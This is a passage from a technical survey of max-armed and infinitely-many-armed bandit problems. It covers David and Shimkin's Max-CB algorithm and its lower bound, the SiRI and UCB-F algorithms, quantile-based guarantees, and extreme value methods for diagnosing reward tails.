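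David and Shimkin, in *Pure Exploration for Max-Quantile Bandits*, study a related problem that connects the two rates. The learner looks for the arm with the highest λ-quantile, the level that an arm's rewards exceed with probability λ. If η is the permitted error in this probability, the number of samples needed per arm is of order λ/η², up to logarithmic factors. For λ = 1/2 this is the familiar 1/η². But if η is about as large as λ, the number is only of order 1/λ, because the learner only needs to find out whether an arm gives rewards above a certain level at all. The search for the highest limit is this easier case, with λ = G(ε).

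### The Max-CB algorithm

David and Shimkin's algorithm, Maximal Confidence Bound or Max-CB, applies optimism under uncertainty to the limits. It uses the confidence term

L = 6 ln(K(1 + ln(1/δ)/G(ε))) + ln(1/δ)

and proceeds as follows.

1. Pull every arm slightly more than L/G(ε_0) times, so that each margin is below ε_0 and the tail bound applies.
2. Give each arm an index equal to its largest reward plus the margin G^(-1)(L/N), where N is its number of pulls so far.
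3. If the arm with the highest index has a margin below ε, stop and return the largest reward seen. Otherwise pull that arm once and go back to step 2.

The result is reliable if the best arm's index never falls below x*. The highest index is then always at least x*. When the learner stops, the arm with the highest index has a margin below ε, so its largest reward must exceed x* − ε.

For each number of pulls, the probability that the best arm's index is too low is at most e^(-L). Since the learner stops when the leading margin falls below ε, no arm gets more than L/G(ε) + 1 pulls. Summing e^(-L) over these pull counts shows that the probability of the best arm's index ever being too low is well below δ.

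The same reasoning limits the pulls of inferior arms. Let d_k = x* − x_k* be the distance from arm k's limit to the highest limit. The learner pulls arm k after the initial phase only if its index is at least x*, so its margin must be at least d_k, which means that the arm has had at most L/G(d_k) pulls. With θ_k for the larger of ε and d_k, but never more than ε_0, David and Shimkin prove that the expected number of samples is at most

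L/G(θ_1) + … + L/G(θ_K) + K,

provided that L − ln(1/δ) is at least 10. For G(ε) = A ε^β, an arm with a limit within ε of the best costs at most L/(A ε^β) pulls, and one with a clearly lower limit costs L/(A d_k^β).

### A lower bound for every algorithm

David and Shimkin also prove the first lower bound for this problem. If G is concave, ε is at most ε_0 and δ is at most about 0.0075, every (ε, δ)-correct algorithm needs on average at least

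(1/32) ln(3/(20δ)) × (the sum of 1/G(θ_k) over all arms except one best arm)

samples. The proof changes one arm at a time. Suppose the learner faces arm k as it really is, and compare this with a world in which arm k has a small probability γ of giving rewards above its old limit, up to x* + ε. In the changed world, the learner has to find one of these rewards. But after N pulls of arm k it has still seen none of them with probability (1 − γ)^N, and it then has no reason to behave differently. To keep this risk below δ, it must pull the arm about ln(1/δ)/γ times.

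The changed arm must still satisfy the tail bound, so γ is at least G(d_k + ε). For a concave G with G(0) = 0, G(d_k + ε) is at most G(d_k) + G(ε), and therefore at most 2G(θ_k) when θ_k is below ε_0. This gives the sum in the theorem.

The function A ε^β is concave only for β ≤ 1. For β = 2, consider an arm with limit x* and tail exactly As² at distance s below it. If the limit moves up to x* + ε, the tail bound requires a probability of at least

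A(s + ε)² = As² + 2Aεs + Aε²

above the level x* − s. Adding Aε² at the top is not enough. An extra 2Aεs must appear at each level below the old limit, where the learner might notice it among ordinary rewards. David and Shimkin leave open whether their lower bound holds for functions that are not concave.

The difficulty arises only for arms whose tails are close to the assumed bound. If the arm's tail is at least 2As², adding 2Aε² at the top is enough, because (s + ε)² never exceeds 2s² + 2ε². The original argument then gives a lower bound of the same order. For general β above 1, the tail must be at least 2^(β−1) times the assumed bound.

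Values of β above 1 are common in practice. Suppose each pull evaluates a smooth function of d parameters at a random point. Near its maximum, the function typically falls off as the square of the distance, so its values are within ε of the maximum in a region with radius of order √ε and volume of order ε^(d/2). Hence β = d/2. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves the corresponding rate, an expected error of at most order n^(-2/d) for random search on such functions. The lower-bound theorem therefore covers searches over one or two parameters. With ten parameters, β is 5, and halving the error takes 32 times as many samples.

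### The error after n samples

The sample bound also gives the error that Max-CB can guarantee with n samples. In the hardest case, all K arms have limits within ε of the best, and the bound is about KL/(A ε^β). Setting this equal to n gives

ε ≈ (KL/(An))^(1/β).

With δ = 1/n², L is of order ln n, so for a fixed number of arms the error is of order (ln n/n)^(1/β).

The introduction to the December 2015 preprint, *The Max K-Armed Bandit*, has a different rate, ln n/n^β in the notation used here. This can't be right when β = 2. With A = 1 and 10,000 samples, the formula gives an error of about 0.00000009, but the largest of 10,000 such rewards is typically about 0.01 below the limit. The theorem's rate is 0.03, ignoring constants. The ICML version has ln n/n^(1/β), which agrees with the theorem except in the power of the logarithm.

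David and Shimkin compare their rate with Carpentier and Valko's n^(-b/((b+1)α)), but the two rates are not comparable because Carpentier and Valko's describes the relative loss under power-law tails with no upper limit.

Equal sampling achieves the same order of error as Max-CB's worst case. If each arm gets n/K pulls, the best arm's largest reward is more than ε below x* with probability at most exp(−nG(ε)/K), which equals 1/n² when ε = (2K ln n/(An))^(1/β). Choosing arms adaptively helps when most arms have clearly lower upper limits, because the learner can then give nearly all its pulls to the best arm. This reduces the error by a factor of about K^(1/β), ignoring constants and logarithms.

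### Two examples with 10,000 arms

David and Shimkin illustrate the role of the limits with two examples. Both have 10,000 arms, G(ε) = 0.01ε, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, so G(ε) is one in a million and L is about 157. Their benchmark is a learner that pulls a random arm each time. Its chance of a reward within ε of x* may be as low as G(ε)/K per pull, so it needs K ln(1/δ)/G(ε) samples, or 6.9 × 10^10.

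In the first example, one arm has a limit of 0.9 and the others have a limit of 0.1. Max-CB's bound allows 157/0.000001, or 1.57 × 10^8, pulls of the best arm. It allows 157/0.008, or about 19,600, pulls of each other arm, which adds up to 1.96 × 10^8 across those arms. The sum for all arms is 3.52 × 10^8 pulls, about 200 times fewer than random sampling needs.

In the second example, one arm has a limit of 0.1 and the other 9,999 have a limit of 0.9. Max-CB may now need 1.57 × 10^8 pulls for almost every arm.

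| Number of samples | One arm at 0.9, the rest at 0.1 | One arm at 0.1, the rest at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any choice of arms | 2.0 × 10^5 | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| Upper bound for Max-CB | 3.52 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Lower bound for random sampling | 3.13 × 10^9 | 3.13 × 10^9 |
| Upper bound for random sampling | 6.9 × 10^10 | 6.9 × 10^10 |

In the second comparison, random sampling has the lower sample bound by a factor of about 23, the ratio of L to ln(1/δ). A learner that samples at random stops after a fixed number of pulls, so its guarantee has to hold only once, whereas Max-CB's confidence bounds have to hold throughout the search. With the numbers in these examples, Max-CB has the lower sample bound if fewer than about 440 of the 10,000 arms share the highest limit.

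Almost all the samples in the second example are used to rule out a higher limit. If the tails match the assumed bound, about one random pull in a million gives a reward within ε of 0.9, so the learner very probably has a good enough reward after 7 million pulls. But those pulls can't confirm that the reward is good enough, because any one of the arms might still have a higher limit.

All these figures are theoretical bounds, and the paper reports no simulations. A referee for ICML, which published the paper, pointed out that they also depend on ε_0. The figure of 3.52 × 10^8 requires the tail bound to hold at distances up to 0.8. If it holds only up to 0.1, the initial phase is eight times as long, and the total rises to about 1.7 × 10^9.

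The lower bound in the first example is small because it leaves out the best arm. If that arm's tail matches the assumed bound exactly, any learner needs about a million pulls on average just to see a reward within ε of 0.9. This number is still far below Max-CB's bound.

### Closing the logarithmic gap

David and Shimkin pose the open challenge of combining the two approaches in one algorithm that does well in both examples. A simple elimination rule comes close to meeting it. The learner pulls all remaining arms equally often. Each time the number of pulls per arm doubles, it drops every arm whose upper confidence bound is no higher than the largest reward so far. It stops once each remaining arm has had ln(2/δ)/G(ε) pulls, and returns the largest reward.

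The result can be wrong because the learner drops the best arm, or because it keeps that arm but never sees a reward within ε of the limit. The learner makes enough pulls at the end to keep the probability of the second error below δ/2. For the first error, it only has to allow for the rounds in which it compares arms. There are about 13 of these in both examples, so a confidence term of about 10 is enough to keep that probability below δ/2 as well.

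Unless it makes an error, this rule needs at most about 3.3 × 10^7 samples in the first example, a tenth of Max-CB's bound. In the second, it never needs more than 7.6 × 10^10 samples, 10% more than random sampling. The extra logarithmic factor no longer applies to arms whose limits are within ε of the best. For other arms, the factor shrinks to the logarithm of the number of doublings, which is a double logarithm in 1/G(ε).

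In their work on quantiles, David and Shimkin double the number of pulls to prove an upper bound that exceeds their lower bound by only a double-logarithmic factor. Later research does not appear to have settled whether this factor is necessary in the search for the highest upper limit.

### When the assumed tail is wrong

The learner may assume more rewards near the limits than there are. David and Shimkin consider tails that satisfy the bound only with cG in place of G, for some c below 1. They prove that Max-CB then returns a reward within

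ε′ = G^(-1)((KL)^(1−c) G(ε)^c)

of x*, with probability at least 1 − δ^c. In the first example, c = 0.9 raises the guaranteed error from 0.0001 to about 0.0017. With c = 0.5, the formula gives an error larger than the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing.

A direct calculation gives a much better result. With the thinner tail, the probability that the best arm's index is too low at a given number of pulls is at most e^(-cL). In the examples, L is 157 and the best arm gets at most about 157 million pulls, so the total probability of failure stays below 0.001 whenever c is above about 0.17. The tails can be almost six times thinner than assumed before the original guarantee fails. This tolerance comes from the factor of 6 in L, which also makes Max-CB use many pulls when the assumption is correct.

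If the learner underestimates how many rewards fall near the limits, its answer becomes more reliable, but the search doesn't get shorter because the stopping rule depends on the assumed G, not on the observed rewards. If the assumed A is ten times too small, the learner takes slightly more than ten times as many samples as it needs.

An ICML referee objected that this analysis covers a wrong constant but not a wrong exponent. A wrong exponent is more serious because it makes the ratio between the true and the assumed tail depend on ε. Suppose the learner assumes a tail of 0.01ε, but the best arm's true tail is ε². The assumption is safe when ε is above 0.01 and too optimistic when ε is below it. With ε = 0.0001, the learner pulls the best arm about 157 million times and still misses the target in about one run in five. With ε = 0.00001, it misses in more than four runs out of five, even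 though it set δ to 0.001.

### When the tail is unknown

The same referee did not see how anyone could guess G when searching for a chemical compound, or for a genetic match in several populations. Some assumption is necessary, as in the search for the highest mean, because the largest rewards could otherwise be arbitrarily rare.

A learner without a tail bound can still guarantee a reward in terms of quantiles. If it pulls each arm ln(1/δ)/λ times, then with probability at least 1 − δ its largest reward is at least the highest upper λ-quantile of any arm. With λ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 3,000 pulls per arm. The guarantee does not bound how far the learner's largest reward is from the highest upper limit.

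Statisticians have also developed ways to estimate an upper limit from the largest rewards. Hall (1982), in *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution*, uses more of the largest values as the sample grows. If the probability of a reward within ε of the limit is A ε^β for small ε, and the sample is large, the average distance from the largest reward to the limit is β times the average distance between the two largest rewards. The learner can therefore use this spacing to estimate how far away the limit is without knowing A, but it still has to know β.

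For β = 1, the learner can compute an upper confidence bound by adding 16% of the gap between the largest and 21st-largest rewards to the largest reward. In large samples, this bound is below the true upper limit 5% of the time. The added amount averages 3.2/(AN), only slightly more than the 3.0/(AN) achievable when A is known. But if β is 2, the same bound is too low 68% of the time.

The learner can also estimate β from the largest rewards. In 1989, Dekkers and de Haan derived a confidence interval for the limit this way and applied their methods to high tides at the Dutch island of Terschelling. *Estimating the end-point of a probability distribution using minimum-distance methods* (Hall and Wang, 1999) constructs intervals from a statistic that doesn't depend on unknown parameters. These methods rely on the largest rewards following a power law near the limit. As with the tail index α,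 the learner can't be sure from the data that it has reached this part of the tail, so the intervals don't give Max-CB a guarantee at a fixed sample size.

For a smooth function, the learner may be able to derive the exponent from the number of parameters. In 1981, de Haan studied the minimum of a function sampled uniformly. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* extends the approach to other sampling distributions and gives a confidence interval for the minimum.

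Some bounded distributions have no suitable β. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) propose an estimator of the upper limit for distributions in the Gumbel class, whose tails can vanish faster than any power of ε. Max-CB can still use a function such as G(ε) = e^(-1/ε) if the learner knows it, but the average number of pulls needed to get within ε of the limit rises from about 22,000 for ε = 0.1 to about 485 million for ε = 0.05.

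Newer algorithms do not need to know G, but they either lack the stopping guarantee or solve a different problem. In MaxUCB, Rezaei Balef and colleagues replace the unknown tail constants with an exploration parameter that the user tunes, and the learner stops at a fixed horizon. *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2025) presents strategies that adapt to an unknown distribution of mean rewards across infinitely many arms. No (ε, δ)-correct algorithm appears to match Max-CB's bounds for a finite set of arms with unknown β.

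## Infinitely many arms and the tail of their means

A learner with more arms than pulls can't try every arm even once. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) gives the example of searching for a biomarker, the biological feature that performs best on average, among too many candidates to test. The standard model assumes infinitely many arms. Each new arm's mean is drawn independently from a fixed distribution called the reservoir, and the learner sees the arm's rewards but never its mean. The relevant tail is therefore the tail of the reservoir, not of the rewards.

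If rewards had no noise, one pull would reveal an arm's mean, and the learner would only be sampling a bounded distribution in search of its upper limit. With noise, the learner must divide its pulls between trying new arms and finding out which of the arms it has tried are good.

### Regular reservoirs

Write μ* for the highest mean that the reservoir can produce. The reservoir is β-regular if there are positive constants A_1 and A_2 such that, for all small ε,

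A_1 ε^β ≤ P(μ > μ* − ε) ≤ A_2 ε^β.

Means spread evenly over an interval have β = 1. A density that falls to zero as the square of the distance from μ* has β = 3 and rarely produces an arm close to the best. Carpentier and Valko note that the condition places the means in the domain of the Weibull law. But the Weibull law also requires regular variation near μ*, which the two bounds don't guarantee because the probability divided by ε^β may oscillate too quickly between A_1 and A_2. The rates below need only the two bounds. Under the Weibull scaling, the best of m arms falls short of μ* by about m^(-1/β).

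### How many arms to try

Trying more arms reduces this shortfall but uses more pulls. Recognizing that an arm with gap Δ is inferior takes about 1/Δ² pulls. Under a β-regular reservoir, the density of gaps near zero is proportional to Δ^(β-1). The rest of the calculation depends on the goal.

When the goal is a large total reward, each pull of an inferior arm adds Δ to the regret. Ruling the arm out takes about 1/Δ² pulls, so it adds about 1/Δ. If β is above 1, the average of 1/Δ over the reservoir is finite. Ruling out inferior arms among m candidates then adds about m to the regret, and playing the best candidate for n rounds adds another n m^(-1/β). These two terms are equal when m = n^(β/(β+1)), which is also the order of the mean regret. If β is below 1, so many arms are close to the best that the average regret from ruling one out grows with the horizon, as n^((1-β)/2). The two terms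 are then equal when m = n^(β/2), and the mean regret is of order √n.

When the goal is to recommend a good arm, each pull uses the same share of the budget whether the arm is good or bad. The relevant average is therefore that of 1/Δ², which is finite only if β is above 2. In that case, the learner can try almost n arms, and its simple regret is about n^(-1/β). If β is below 2, arms close to the best use most of the pulls. Getting within ε of μ* takes about ε^(-β) arms, with an average of about ε^(-(2-β)) pulls per arm. The total is about ε^(-2) pulls, so the simple regret is about n^(-1/2).

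The rate changes at β = 1 for one goal and at β = 2 for the other because pulls of near-best arms hardly reduce the total reward but do use up the budget. Carpentier and Valko describe the same difference in terms of exploration, saying that a learner can try more arms when it doesn't need to collect reward while exploring.

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 pulls, without constants or logarithmic factors.

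| n = 10,000 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms to try for a large total | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mean regret | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mean regret per pull | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Arms to try for a good recommendation | 100 | 10,000 |
| Simple regret | 0.01 | 0.046 |

With β = 3 and a budget of 10,000 pulls, trying 10,000 arms would leave no pulls for testing any arm twice. The algorithm described below instead tries about n/ln n arms, or 1,086 if we ignore its constant. The best of these is about 0.097 short of μ*, hardly better than the 0.1 per pull lost by a learner that maximizes total reward. With a million pulls, the shortfalls are 0.024 and 0.032, respectively. Pure exploration has a clearly better exponent, but its advantage becomes substantial only after many pulls.

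### Regret when the total counts

Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, prove these rates for the mean regret, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, UCB-F, draws the number of arms given by the calculation and runs an upper-confidence rule on them. Its confidence margins can be much smaller than usual, growing as ln ln t instead of ln t. Losing the best arm through bad luck does less harm here than with a fixed set of arms, because other arms are nearly as good. A variant, UCB-AIR, adds new arms over time, so it doesn't need to know the horizon.

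Wang and colleagues also prove that every learner has mean regret of at least order n^(β/(β+1)). To do better, a learner would have to use most of its pulls on an arm with a gap well below n^(-1/(β+1)). Finding such an arm requires trying more than n^(β/(β+1)) arms, and for most of them the first pull alone adds a constant amount of regret.

For 0-or-1 rewards with μ* = 1, even the constant is known. Donald Berry and colleagues opened the subject in 1997 with this case and a uniform reservoir. They showed that no learner can have regret below about √(2n), which is 141 for 10,000 pulls. Chan and Hu (2018), in *Infinite Arms Bandit*, explain such constants by means of an idealized learner. It pulls each new arm until the first 0, is then told the arm's mean, and keeps the arm for good if the gap is at most ζ. Under a uniform reservoir it tries 1/ζ arms on average, each at the cost of one failure,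 and the arm it keeps has an average gap of ζ/2. The regret is

1/ζ + nζ/2,

which is smallest at ζ = √(2/n), where it equals √(2n). With 10,000 pulls, the idealized learner tries about 71 arms and accepts a gap of up to 0.014. If P(μ > 1 − ε) ≈ A ε^β, the same calculation gives ((β+1)/A)^(1/(β+1)) n^(β/(β+1)), or 1,414 for β = 3 and A = 1. Thomas Bonald and Alexandre Proutière proved in 2013 that this is the exact lower bound.

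Real learners have to judge an arm from its rewards. Switching arms at every failure abandons good arms too soon and gives a regret of about n/ln n, or 1,086 for 10,000 pulls. Berry and colleagues instead keep the first arm that gives √n successes in a row, which lowers the regret to at most about 2√n, or 200. Bonald and Proutière check each arm twice, with a low target at its first failure and a higher one at a later failure. The first check removes poor arms quickly, and the second is more accurate. As the second check moves to later failures, the regret approaches the lower bound. Chan and Hu reach the corresponding bound for general rewards of at most 1 by comparing a confidence bound for each arm with a target. The best target depends only on the reservoir, and they also give a version that sets the target from the data.

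### The SiRI algorithm

Carpentier and Valko's algorithm for simple regret, SiRI ("Simple Regret for Infinitely many arms"), takes β and the horizon n as inputs and works as follows.

1. Draw m arms from the reservoir and pull each once. Up to a constant, m is n^(β/2) if β is below 2, n/(ln n)² if β = 2 and n/ln n if β is above 2.
2. Give each arm an index equal to its average reward plus 2√(CL/T) + 2CL/T, where T is its number of pulls, C is a constant that bounds the size of the rewards and L is about ln(n/(Tδ)).
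3. Pull the arm with the highest index T more times, which doubles its number of pulls. Repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Recommend the arm with the most pulls.

The margin is the same as in an algorithm designed to earn a large total reward. Dividing by T inside the logarithm removes a logarithmic factor from the final bound. The main difference from UCB-F is the number of arms.

The proof sorts the arms by their gaps. Of the m arms, about m 2^(-u) lie within 2^(-u/β) of μ*, and ruling out an arm at that distance takes about 2^(2u/β) pulls, so the arms at this distance take about m 2^(u(2/β-1)) pulls in total. This total increases with u when β < 2, so most pulls go to the few arms closest to the best, and decreases with u when β > 2, so most pulls go to the many poor arms. At β = 2 the total is about the same for every u, which is why extra logarithms appear there.

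With high probability, SiRI's simple regret is at most of order

- n^(-1/2) for β < 2
- n^(-1/2) ln n for β = 2
- (ln n/n)^(1/β) for β > 2,

apart from factors in ln ln n in the last two cases. One statement of the theorem has (n ln n)^(-1/β) for β > 2, but this must be a misprint because it would be below the paper's own lower bound. That bound is of order n^(-1/2) for β below 2 and n^(-1/β) otherwise. For every learner, some β-regular reservoir leads to at least this much regret with probability above 1/3. SiRI is therefore optimal up to a constant for β below 2. For larger β, Carpentier and Valko conjecture that the true rate includes the logarithm.

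The constant in the bound for β < 2 includes the 96th power of ln ln(1/δ), which is about 4.5 × 10^17 at δ = 0.01. The bound establishes the rate, but a constant this large makes it uninformative at any particular horizon.

The lower bound also implies that the √n regret can't be improved in general when β and μ* are both below 1, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. Recommending each arm in proportion to its pulls gives an expected simple regret of R_n/n. Since this can't always be below order n^(-1/2), the mean regret R_n can't always be below order √n. For β = 1/2 and 10,000 pulls, √n is 100, while n^(β/(β+1)) is about 22.

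In simulations, UCB-F recommended good arms for β = 1, slightly worse ones for β = 2 and much worse ones for β = 3. SiRI did about as well as lil'UCB, an established algorithm for identifying the best of finitely many arms, but lil'UCB needed the number of arms to draw as an input.

### When the best arms have little noise

A reward between 0 and 1 whose mean is 1 − Δ has a variance of at most Δ. If μ* = 1, the best arms are therefore almost free of noise, and ruling out an arm takes only about 1/Δ pulls instead of 1/Δ². We can repeat the earlier calculation with this number of pulls.

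| Goal | Cost of ruling out an arm with gap Δ | Rate for small β | Rate for large β | Change at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large total, μ* < 1 | 1/Δ in reward | n^(1/2) | n^(β/(β+1)) | β = 1 |
| Good recommendation, general | 1/Δ² pulls | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/β) | β = 2 |
| Large total, μ* = 1 | constant in reward | n^(β/(β+1)) | n^(β/(β+1)) | none |
| Good recommendation, μ* = 1 | 1/Δ pulls | n^(-1) | n^(-1/β) | β = 1 |

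The simple regret can't fall below order 1/n, because an arm that fails once in n pulls on average often doesn't fail at all during the game. For β = 1 and 10,000 pulls, the low noise reduces the simple regret from about 0.01 to 0.0001, ignoring logarithms. For β = 3, the low noise doesn't change the rate, because the difficulty is finding a good arm rather than recognizing it.

To benefit from low noise, the learner has to detect it. UCB-F does this by using each arm's observed variance in the margin, and Carpentier and Valko propose the same change to SiRI. But as printed, their modified algorithm draws only about n^(β/2) arms when β is below 2. The best of these is about n^(-1/2) short of μ*, so the algorithm can't reach the faster rate. To do so, it would have to draw about n^β arms, up to a maximum of n/ln n.

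### Learning β

SiRI and UCB-F both need β to decide how many arms to draw. Carpentier and Valko show that the learner can estimate it first. It draws N = n^(1/4) arms and pulls each N times, which uses only √n pulls. It then finds the fraction p of arms whose average reward lies within N^(-κ) of the highest average, and estimates β by

−ln p/(κ ln N).

If the probability of a gap below ε is exactly ε^β, then p is about N^(-κβ) and the formula gives β. The exponent κ must be below 1/2 so that noise in the averages is small compared with the distance N^(-κ), and below 1/β so that the best arm drawn is close enough to μ*.

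The error shrinks only as 1/ln N. If the probability is 2ε instead of ε, as for means spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, then with κ = 1/4 and 1,000 arms the estimate is about 0.6 instead of 1. This convergence is still fast enough for the rate, because an error of c/ln n in β multiplies the number of arms, n^(β/2), by the constant e^(c/2). SiRI's guarantees still hold up to factors in ln ln n when the estimate replaces β.

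The paper sets κ to 1/ln ln ln n, which falls below 1/2 only when n exceeds about 10^702. At realistic horizons, the learner would have to use a fixed value instead.

ExtremeHunter, by contrast, can't reliably estimate the second-order exponent ρ that its margins depend on, because ρ describes a departure from a power law that can be too small to detect. The exponent β can be estimated directly by counting the arms close to the best. SiRI can also tolerate a less accurate estimate, because it only has to draw roughly the right number of arms, whereas ExtremeHunter must bound the error of a prediction. Even so, the learner can't verify β at a given horizon. A reservoir may look like β = 1 down to a distance of 0.01 from μ* and like β = 3 below that. The guarantee holds only once n is large compared with unknown constants.

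Another approach, which avoids β, is successive halving. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam, 2018) uses it. The learner draws m arms, pulls each once, discards the worse half, pulls each survivor twice, discards the worse half again, and so on. With 1,024 arms, this takes ten rounds of 1,024 pulls each. A single pull gives little information about an arm, so the learner discards many good arms in the first rounds. But better arms survive more often, so their share of the population rises.

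For a β-regular reservoir, the number of pulls needed to get within ε of μ* with probability 1 − δ is about

ε^(-2) ln(1/δ) + ε^(-β),

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of checking one good arm and the second the cost of finding it, and they change places at β = 2. Successive halving achieves this for any reservoir shape, provided that an arm with a higher mean is also more likely to have a higher average. The matching lower bound covers only learners that never return to an arm they have left. Aziz and colleagues consider this a reasonable restriction, since the rewards of one arm carry no information about another.

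### Guarantees in terms of quantiles

If we assume nothing about the reservoir, near-best arms could be arbitrarily rare, so no fixed number of pulls guarantees finding an arm with mean close to μ*. The learner can instead aim to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm whose mean is within ε of the top fraction η of the reservoir.

Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, do this in two phases. The learner draws ln(2/δ)/η arms, which almost certainly include one from the top fraction η, and then identifies the best of them. For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it draws 369 arms. The number of pulls grows as ln²(1/δ), because a smaller δ requires both more arms and more pulls of each.

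Gong and Sellke (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, remove the second logarithm. Their learner first estimates the mean that marks the top fraction. It then draws new arms one at a time, tests each briefly and accepts the first whose average is well above the required level. The expected number of pulls is at most of order

ln(1/η) ln(1/δ)/(η ε²),

and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case except by the factor ln(1/η). A strict limit of N pulls makes the problem harder, since the learner can't spend extra pulls in the rare runs that need them. For a known target level, Gong and Sellke show that the best possible failure probability is then about exp(−cN/(ln N)²), where c depends on the target and on ε but not on η.

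Doing without a tail assumption requires more pulls. Under a β-regular reservoir, the top fraction η = ε^β consists of arms within about ε of μ*. Substituting this η into the quantile bound gives ε^(-(β+2)) pulls, compared with ε^(-2) + ε^(-β) for a learner that relies on regularity. Ignoring constants, these are 100,000 and about 1,100 pulls for β = 3 and ε = 0.1. The quantile bound must hold even for a reservoir in which every other arm is only ε worse than the target, so each takes ε^(-2) pulls to reject. In a β-regular reservoir with large β, most arms are much worse than that and take only a few pulls to reject.

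### Rewards that change

Means may also drift after the learner has found a good arm. In *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (Suk and Kim, 2025), each arm's initial mean comes from the reservoir, and an adversary who has seen all past choices and rewards can then change it. Each round's regret is measured against 1, which is always the highest possible mean.

Suppose the means of the pulled arms fall L times, by a total of V. Suk and Kim's learner has regret of at most order

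(L+1)^(1/(β+1)) n^(β/(β+1)) or V^(1/(β+2)) n^((β+1)/(β+2)) + n^(β/(β+1)),

whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't need to know L or V, which earlier algorithms did, though it still uses β. The first expression is what we get by dividing the game into L + 1 equal parts and starting afresh in each. For β = 1 and 10,000 pulls, the regret is of order 100 without changes and 332 with ten falls. An earlier lower bound has the same order.

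Increases in the means don't appear in the bound. The learner already knows that the best possible mean, μ*, is 1, so an arm that improves loses less without setting a new standard to discover. The algorithm also relies on knowing μ*. It draws about n^(β/(β+1)) arms, pulls at random from those it hasn't dropped, and drops an arm once its estimated total shortfall from 1 is too large. When no arms are left, it draws new ones. If μ* were unknown, the learner could not measure this shortfall from the rewards alone.

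### Means with no upper limit

All these regret rates require a finite μ*. If the means themselves have a power-law tail, P(μ > x) ≈ C x^(-α), there is no best mean, and both mean regret and simple regret are infinite or undefined. No published work appears to give regret or identification rates for such reservoirs. The closest result is in *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), which studies how a firm should divide a limited number of test users among possible innovations. A few large tests are best when the distribution of the innovations' true effects has a moderate tail, but many small tests are best when the tail is very heavy, because even a small test can detect a huge success.

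A direct calculation for the bandit problem leads to the same conclusion. Let α = 2 and C = 1, and suppose each reward is the arm's mean plus normal noise with variance 1. A learner with 10,000 pulls can pull 10,000 arms once each and recommend the arm with the highest reward. The best of these arms has an expected mean of about 177, while the largest noise term is about 4, so the recommended arm's mean is at most about 4 below the best on average. If the reservoir were bounded, single pulls would reveal little, because the means of many arms would differ by less than the noise.

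A large total is harder to achieve. The learner can try m arms once each and then keep the best, which earns about (n − m)(Cm)^(1/α) Γ(1 − 1/α). This is largest at m = n/(α+1), so for α = 2 the learner should spend a third of the game exploring, however long the game is. Under a β-regular reservoir, the share of pulls spent on exploration tends to zero as the game gets longer. For α = 2 and 10,000 pulls, the total is about 680,000, or 38% of what the learner would earn by pulling the best of 10,000 arms from the start. No learner can earn more than about α/(α+1) of what that best arm would give, or 67% here, because after t rounds it has seen at most t arms. A learner that keeps looking for better arms throughout the game might come closer to this limit.

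These calculations assume α > 1 and noise with a light tail. If the noise has a power-law tail with a smaller exponent than the means, the highest reward usually comes from the noise, and the learner must pull promising arms again to check their means. It appears to be an open question how many arms it should then try and how often it should pull each one. Quantile guarantees still make sense, but they set a low standard when the tail of the means is heavy. For α = 2 and C = 1, a mean of 10 puts an arm in the top 1%, while the best of the 369 arms in the earlier example has an expected mean of 34.

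## Which tails observed payoffs have

The algorithms in the earlier sections differ mainly in their assumptions about large rewards, so choosing among them for a real problem requires evidence about its tail. Samples provide this evidence, but few of them come from the tail.

### Diagnosing a tail

The block-maxima method is one of two ways statisticians fit the limit laws to data. It divides the samples into blocks, records the largest value in each, and fits the combined limit law to these maxima. The estimated shape parameter γ indicates the type of tail: positive for a power law (γ = 1/α), negative for a tail with an upper limit (γ = −1/β), and zero for the Gumbel class.

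This method discards a lot of information. With 1,000 samples in blocks of 50, it keeps only 20 values, and it drops the second-highest value in a block even if that value exceeds most other maxima. The alternative is to keep every sample above a high threshold θ. Asai and Wissow (2026), in *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning*, describe the theorem behind this approach, which bears the names of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. Above a high threshold, the excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto law,

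P(X − θ > y | X > θ) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(-1/γ),

where σ is a scale. For γ = 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(-y/σ). Asai and Wissow state the theorem for any distribution, but it requires the same regularity as the limit laws for maxima.

The law is exact in three simple cases. If rewards have the tail C x^(-α), the chance that a reward above θ exceeds θ + y is (1 + y/θ)^(-α), so γ = 1/α and σ = θ/α. Exponential rewards have the same excess distribution at every threshold, so γ = 0. Rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 have excesses spread evenly between 0 and 1 − θ, so γ = −1.

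There are often too few excesses to determine the sign of γ. When γ is above −1/2, the maximum-likelihood estimate from k excesses has a standard error of about (1 + γ)/√k. If a learner keeps the top 50 of 1,000 samples as excesses and estimates γ as 0, the standard error is 0.14, so the data are compatible with anything from an upper limit with β = 3.5 to a power law with α = 3.5.

These possibilities lead to very different predictions. With σ = 1, the level that one reward in 100,000 exceeds is 4.1 above the threshold if γ = −0.2, 8.5 if γ = 0, and 22.5 if γ = 0.2. The learner needs at least 100 excesses, or 2,000 samples at the same threshold, even to separate γ = 0 from γ = 0.2 by two standard errors.

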